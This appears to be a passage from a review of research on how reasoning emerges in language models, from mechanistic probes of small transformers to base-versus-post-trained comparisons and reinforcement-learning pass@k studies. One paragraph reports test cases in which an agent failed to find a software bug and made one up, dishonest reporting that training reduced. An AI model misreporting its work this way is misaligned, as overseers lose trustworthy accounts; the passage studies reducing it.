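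With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. The model seemed to be taking a shortcut that the arithmetic allowed. If an input is 10, for instance, old values of 3 and 8 both lead to 31, because 3 × 10 + 1 is 31 and 8 × 10 + 1 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Whether the old value was 3 or 8 then has no effect on later steps. After enough steps like this, most of the early history no longer matters, and a model can often find the answer from the last few inputs.

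If this explanation is right, the shortcut should fail when every step preserves the differences between earlier values. Dividing by a prime instead of 50 has this effect, as long as no input is a multiple of that prime. When Liang and Pan made this change, accuracy fell and the intermediate values became hard to read or disappeared. They found the same pattern in another task, where they could directly control how many steps erased earlier information.

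Giving a network room for intermediate steps, and training it to match a version of itself that writes them out, doesn't ensure that it will carry out those steps. The evidence comes from a three-layer model with six vectors, which can't show what a large model trained this way would do.

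## What prediction alone produces and what later training adds

Most of the mechanisms that researchers have traced in large models come from post-trained assistants such as Claude, so either stage of training could have produced them. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, but these results show what prediction, later training and long written reasoning achieve together. To isolate the effect of prediction, researchers can train small networks only on the next-token loss, or compare a large base model with the assistant built from it.

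### Finding a path through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer network with 1.2 million weights to find paths through trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes connected by arrows, which lead from a root through branches to end nodes called leaves. The network is given the arrows, a goal leaf and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It trained on 150,000 trees, a small fraction of the possible ones, and got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

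Suppose the correct path is 4→9→7→12, and node 4 also leads to node 2. After reading the goal and the root, the network has to choose between 9 and 2. The arrows leaving 4 don't settle this, so the network works backwards from the goal:

1. **Store the arrows.** In the first layer, attention copies the start of each arrow to the position of its end. The position of "7" in 9→7 then contains both numbers.
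2. **Fetch the goal.** The same layer copies 12 to the last position in the prompt.
3. **Climb one level.** In the second layer, attention finds the arrow that ends at 12 and brings back its start, 7.
4. **Climb again.** The third layer does the same with 7 and brings back 9, which is one of the two options.

Each further layer can climb one more level, so six layers can trace a path of up to five arrows. To test this account, the researchers took pairs of trees that had the same node at a given height above the goal. They replaced the output of the attention head responsible for that height in one tree with its output in the other. The swap should do no harm if the output carries only that node, since any other information would come from the wrong tree. For paths of up to five arrows, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

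For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at once, using positions whose tokens have no further use, such as commas. It then joins the pieces at the last position. Replacing the activity at these spare positions with activity from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four arrows, but a clear effect on paths longer than five. DeepSeek V3 used meaningless dots in a similar way.

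The last two layers add a cruder method. They raise the scores of the current node's children, except for leaves, since a leaf can't lead to a more distant goal. The same small network therefore has both a reasoning-like process and a shortcut that helps when the goal is too far away for that process to reach.

Next-token training succeeded here but failed on the path-star task, where only the first choice is hard. A path through one of these trees can branch again further down, and a choice close to the goal needs only one or two backward steps. These easier choices probably teach the network a lookup that it can then repeat. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task in a one-layer transformer. The model writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it, using written steps in place of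 more layers.

### Choosing the steps before writing them

In an earlier part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks of about GPT-2's size on artificial school math problems. A simple problem might state, in words and in scrambled order, that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and then ask for Y. The solution in the training text would contain the steps for X and then Y, but not E, because Y doesn't depend on it.

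The harder set of training problems needed up to 21 operations. Problems of that length alone have at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, and the researchers tested the networks only on patterns they had kept out of training. The networks solved about 99% of problems of lengths used in training. Accuracy fell on longer problems, to around 80% on the hardest, which needed up to 32 operations.

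On the usual kind of problem, correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. The written reasoning alone can't explain this, because the network has to choose a useful quantity to calculate before it writes anything. Some of the work therefore happens inside the network, even when every calculation appears in the text. This may be why depth mattered so much. A narrow 16-layer network solved harder problems than a wide 4-layer one with twice as many weights, though both wrote out their steps.

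Ye and colleagues looked for this hidden computation by cutting the text off after the question, adding the name of one quantity, and training a probe to predict whether the answer depended on it. The probe was right more than 99% of the time for problems of familiar length and about 95% for the longest. Other probes could identify which quantities the network had already computed, their values, and which quantities it could compute next.

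The probes also helped explain mistakes. When the researchers swapped in a new question, the networks sometimes computed a quantity they didn't need. In 51% to 83% of these cases, depending on the test, the probe had wrongly classed that quantity as necessary. This suggests that the networks rely on the information the probe reads, although the researchers didn't test this by changing that information.

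A weakness of this method is that adding the name of a quantity could let the network work out only then whether the answer depends on it. The same probe did much worse on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply learning the task itself, but this doesn't show that the trained network had a complete list of the relevant quantities in advance. The absence of unnecessary steps is firmer evidence, but it supports only the conclusion that the network had found a suitable next step each time.

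Ye and colleagues were surprised that probes could detect which quantities depended on which before the network had seen any question, even for quantities that turned out not to matter. They describe this as a skill beyond what the training data required. Pre-caching may be a simpler explanation. The question could be about any of the quantities, so information about how they depend on one another helps the network predict the solution that follows.

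### Learning cause and effect from text

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn associations but not cause and effect, so they should fail at questions about what would happen if someone intervened, or what would have happened if things had been different. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a network can passively read about other people's interventions. For example, in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Alice works out how either growing or shrinking would get her into the garden, then eats a cake and grows.

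They tested the idea on 59,049 miniature causal systems, each with four variables:

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ over i < j of w_ij × V_i

U_j is random noise, and every weight w is −1, 0 or 1. In one such system, V₂ might equal V₁ plus noise. If V₁ was 0.5 and V₂ was 0.6, the noise must have been 0.1, so setting V₁ to 2 would have made V₂ 2.1. Working out a counterfactual like this requires inferring the noise from what happened, changing one variable and recalculating the rest.

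Butkus and Kriegeskorte gave each system an arbitrary four-letter name and described it in a simple made-up language. Some strings reported the values of the variables, often after someone had set one or two of them. Others contained counterfactual questions and their answers. A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next token of these strings, but its training data included no counterfactual questions about 1,000 of the systems. When tested on these questions, it had an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.24 for always giving the average answer. They argue that the transformer must have combined what it had learned about each system with a method it had learned from other systems.

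Probes could read many of the weights from the network's activity at the system's name. In one example, the researchers altered the activity until the probe read a weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's predictions moved to the values that the altered system would produce. This passes the tests for a reasoning-like process unusually well, since the answer follows the edited representation and the method works for new combinations. However, the probes read only one weight almost perfectly. At their best layers, they got the other nine right 50% to 77% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The network's answers were too accurate for it to lack that much information, so it probably stores some of the weights in a form that a linear probe can't read.

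The experiment is evidence against Pearl's general claim, but it doesn't show that a network could invent counterfactual reasoning from reports of interventions alone. This network had seen worked counterfactuals for more than 58,000 other systems.

### From puzzles to ordinary text

These networks had no post-training, so next-token prediction alone can produce reasoning-like processes. But training on the puzzles shares only its objective with training on natural text. Each network's examples all trained the same skill, and its designers had removed most of the shortcuts. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on about 1.2 million strings in each of 300 rounds, all about the same family of systems. On the internet, an example that rewards combining two particular facts may appear once among millions of sentences that reward something else.

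The format was also unusually convenient because Brinkmann and colleagues used separate tokens for a node at the start of an arrow and the same node at its end, and analysed only prompts that listed the arrows from the leaves up. They say their findings don't support the broader claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities. Large models trained on more natural text have done worse on some apparently easier tasks, such as combining two birth-year statements from a prompt.

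The puzzles show what next-token prediction can produce under favourable conditions, but finding out what it produces from ordinary text requires looking at large base models. Unlike the puzzles, natural text has the advantage of requiring thousands of related skills at once. The base model OLMo, for example, occasionally combined facts that had never appeared together in its training text.

### The J-space before and after post-training

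*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a production version of Claude with the base model Anthropic made it from. Both have a J-space, the small set of representations that a model can put into words and reason with, but the contents differ.

In one example, a user mentions having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is a dangerous overdose. The researchers read the J-space at the word "is", before the user had asked for anything:

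| Dose | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

In the examples the researchers examined, the base and post-trained models gave similar replies to the same message. The base model could therefore write as a concerned assistant would, but it tended to represent the concern only once it was writing the reply. The post-trained model represented the assistant's reaction while it was still reading the message. The pattern was similar when users mentioned a bereavement in passing, described a hazard without recognising it, or asked the model to think of something and keep it secret. Each of these sets had only seven to ten prompts.

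Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the change occurs because an assistant no longer has to predict what the user writes. A base model needs its representations at the user's words to predict the next word, whereas an assistant can use those positions to prepare its answer.

Post-training also seems to add signs that the model is monitoring itself. The researchers asked both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied the sentence perfectly, and in nearly every trial the forbidden concept appeared in the J-space anyway. The difference was in what else appeared, across 40 concepts:

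| Word in the J-space readings | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| A word beginning with "fail" | 17% of trials | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

Neither word appeared in either model when it was told to think about the concept. The post-trained model may have noticed its failure, but the words could also be a reaction to being told not to think of something. The models almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes to compare, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out the second explanation. The base model's figures are also well above zero, so post-training may have strengthened a response that was already there.

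Two other experiments support the same conclusion. When the post-trained model played a character other than Claude, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the start of its reply, but they never did in the base model's readings of the same transcripts. When the researchers made the post-trained model begin its reply by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, "BUT" appeared in the J-space, though the model still argued for the option in 88% of cases. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the comparison between the base and post-trained models one of the paper's most arresting results, because the base model seems to have a workspace but no self-monitoring, and their theory of consciousness treats these as separate requirements.

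These comparisons rely on readings, which don't show that the added content affects what the model does. A training experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 gives better evidence. The researchers took unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to pause and reflect, and trained the model to answer with a reflection on principles such as honesty. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases where an agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. The model's average dishonesty score when reporting on the work fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-space vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, while removing them from the original model made no difference. Later training had put new content into the workspace, and that content caused most of the change in behaviour.

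Nobody yet knows when the J-space forms during pretraining, or whether it does so gradually.

### What many attempts reveal

If any stage of post-training teaches reasoning, it is probably reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use the ones it has more reliably.

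Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers sample n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and average this over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

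C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many. This happened across several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, and concluded that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

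A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. It will usually solve none or one on the first try, but almost certainly all ten within 256 tries. If training makes it solve seven every time and the other three never, it will solve seven on the first try and no more with additional tries.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) gives a good reason to expect some such limit, which is that reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct solution only if the model happens to produce one. But pass@k tends to overstate what a base model can do. If the answer is a small whole number, a few of 256 attempts may reach it by luck or by faulty reasoning. And someone who doesn't know the answer still has to work out which attempt to trust.

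### Steering a base model

A more direct approach is to see how little it takes to make a base model reason like a trained one. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine pairs of models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's written reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each category, they found a vector that made the base model write that kind of sentence.

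They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the trained model processes the same text. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid writes it. When they disagree, the hybrid uses the trained model's activity to determine which category should come next and adds that category's vector to the base model. If the base model solved 40% of problems, the trained model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid would have recovered 75% of the gap between the other two.

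The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for four models trained by reinforcement learning, while steering only 5% to 12% of tokens. They used too few vectors to have been copying memorised solutions. This suggests that the base models could already carry out the individual operations and that training mainly taught the models when to use them.

The division between "how" and "when" is less clear than the paper's title implies. The trained model processes every token and determines where the hybrid gets help, which could be a large part of the skill. A student who can check a calculation but never realises that one needs checking isn't yet good at mathematics. The researchers also fitted the vectors to make the base model predict the trained model's next token, so the vectors may contain some of what training added.

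The title doesn't fit the other models in the study. Four learned by distillation, in which developers train a model to predict solutions written by a stronger one. Their hybrids recovered only about 11% of the gap, and the two smallest recovered essentially none of it. The hybrid of a ninth model, which learned from written demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning, recovered about 20%. All four reinforcement-learning models came from one project, so the difference could partly reflect how that project trained them. But the difference agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can introduce new patterns of reasoning.

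Distillation uses the next-token loss, so the training that added most to what the base model could do in these studies was further next-token prediction, on text that contained better reasoning. The choice of text seems to matter as much as the choice between prediction and reward as the objective.

### Problems gained and lost

A total score can hide new abilities if a model also loses old ones, so *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model became able to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, both on problems like the training ones and on a separate benchmark. Over the same period, it lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly cancelled out the gains. When the researchers trained only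 on problems that the base model had failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

That last result is the stronger reply to Yue and colleagues. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in a thousand chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and would have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without further training. Some of the newly solved problems may reflect this kind of luck, but it wouldn't raise the score on a whole benchmark.

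*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines problems that a base model solves only occasionally, where repeated attempts are most useful. It finds that ordinary reinforcement learning can eliminate these rare successes even as the first-attempt score improves. A method designed to protect them did better, mostly by preserving more of them rather than by finding new solutions. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

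*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. If a solution needs n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the solution is:

chance of success = pⁿ

If a problem takes 30 steps and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem about once in 44,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If the chance per step rises to 95%, the model succeeds in 21% of attempts. It can now solve the problem in a practical number of attempts without having learned any new kind of step. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether abilities are defined by the steps a model can take or the problems it can solve.

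### New combinations of old skills

Another possibility is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine its skills in new ways. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* using Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 54 as (25 − 7) × 3. The researchers classified solutions by how their operations nest and treated each smaller calculation as a reusable skill.

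After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions were nested in ways they had never seen. They learned balanced shapes, like (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They still struggled with solutions like a − (b × (c + d)), where most of the operations are on the right. One reason could be that a model writing from left to right has to write "a −" before it has worked out what to subtract, which requires planning that many models do only over short distances.

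Larger models show a similar effect. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of test questions that joined three problems, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both versions of each model had reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from practice at combining problems. The comparison doesn't show how often the base models could have succeeded with many attempts.

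Experiments on artificial skills have given conflicting results about what a model must learn before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine skills. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine two skills once it has each of them separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the separate skills was not enough in its tests, which used chains of small algebra problems where each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts improved a model that had seen some two-part chains in its earlier supervised training, but not a model that had learned the same separate skills without any chains.

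A model that was never trained on chains of reasoning steps may never produce a correct one, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reward. Large base models are less likely to have this problem because they were trained on many worked solutions in which one result leads to the next. If this explanation is right, how much reinforcement learning can add will depend on which combinations of steps the model can already produce, at least occasionally, after training on next-token prediction.
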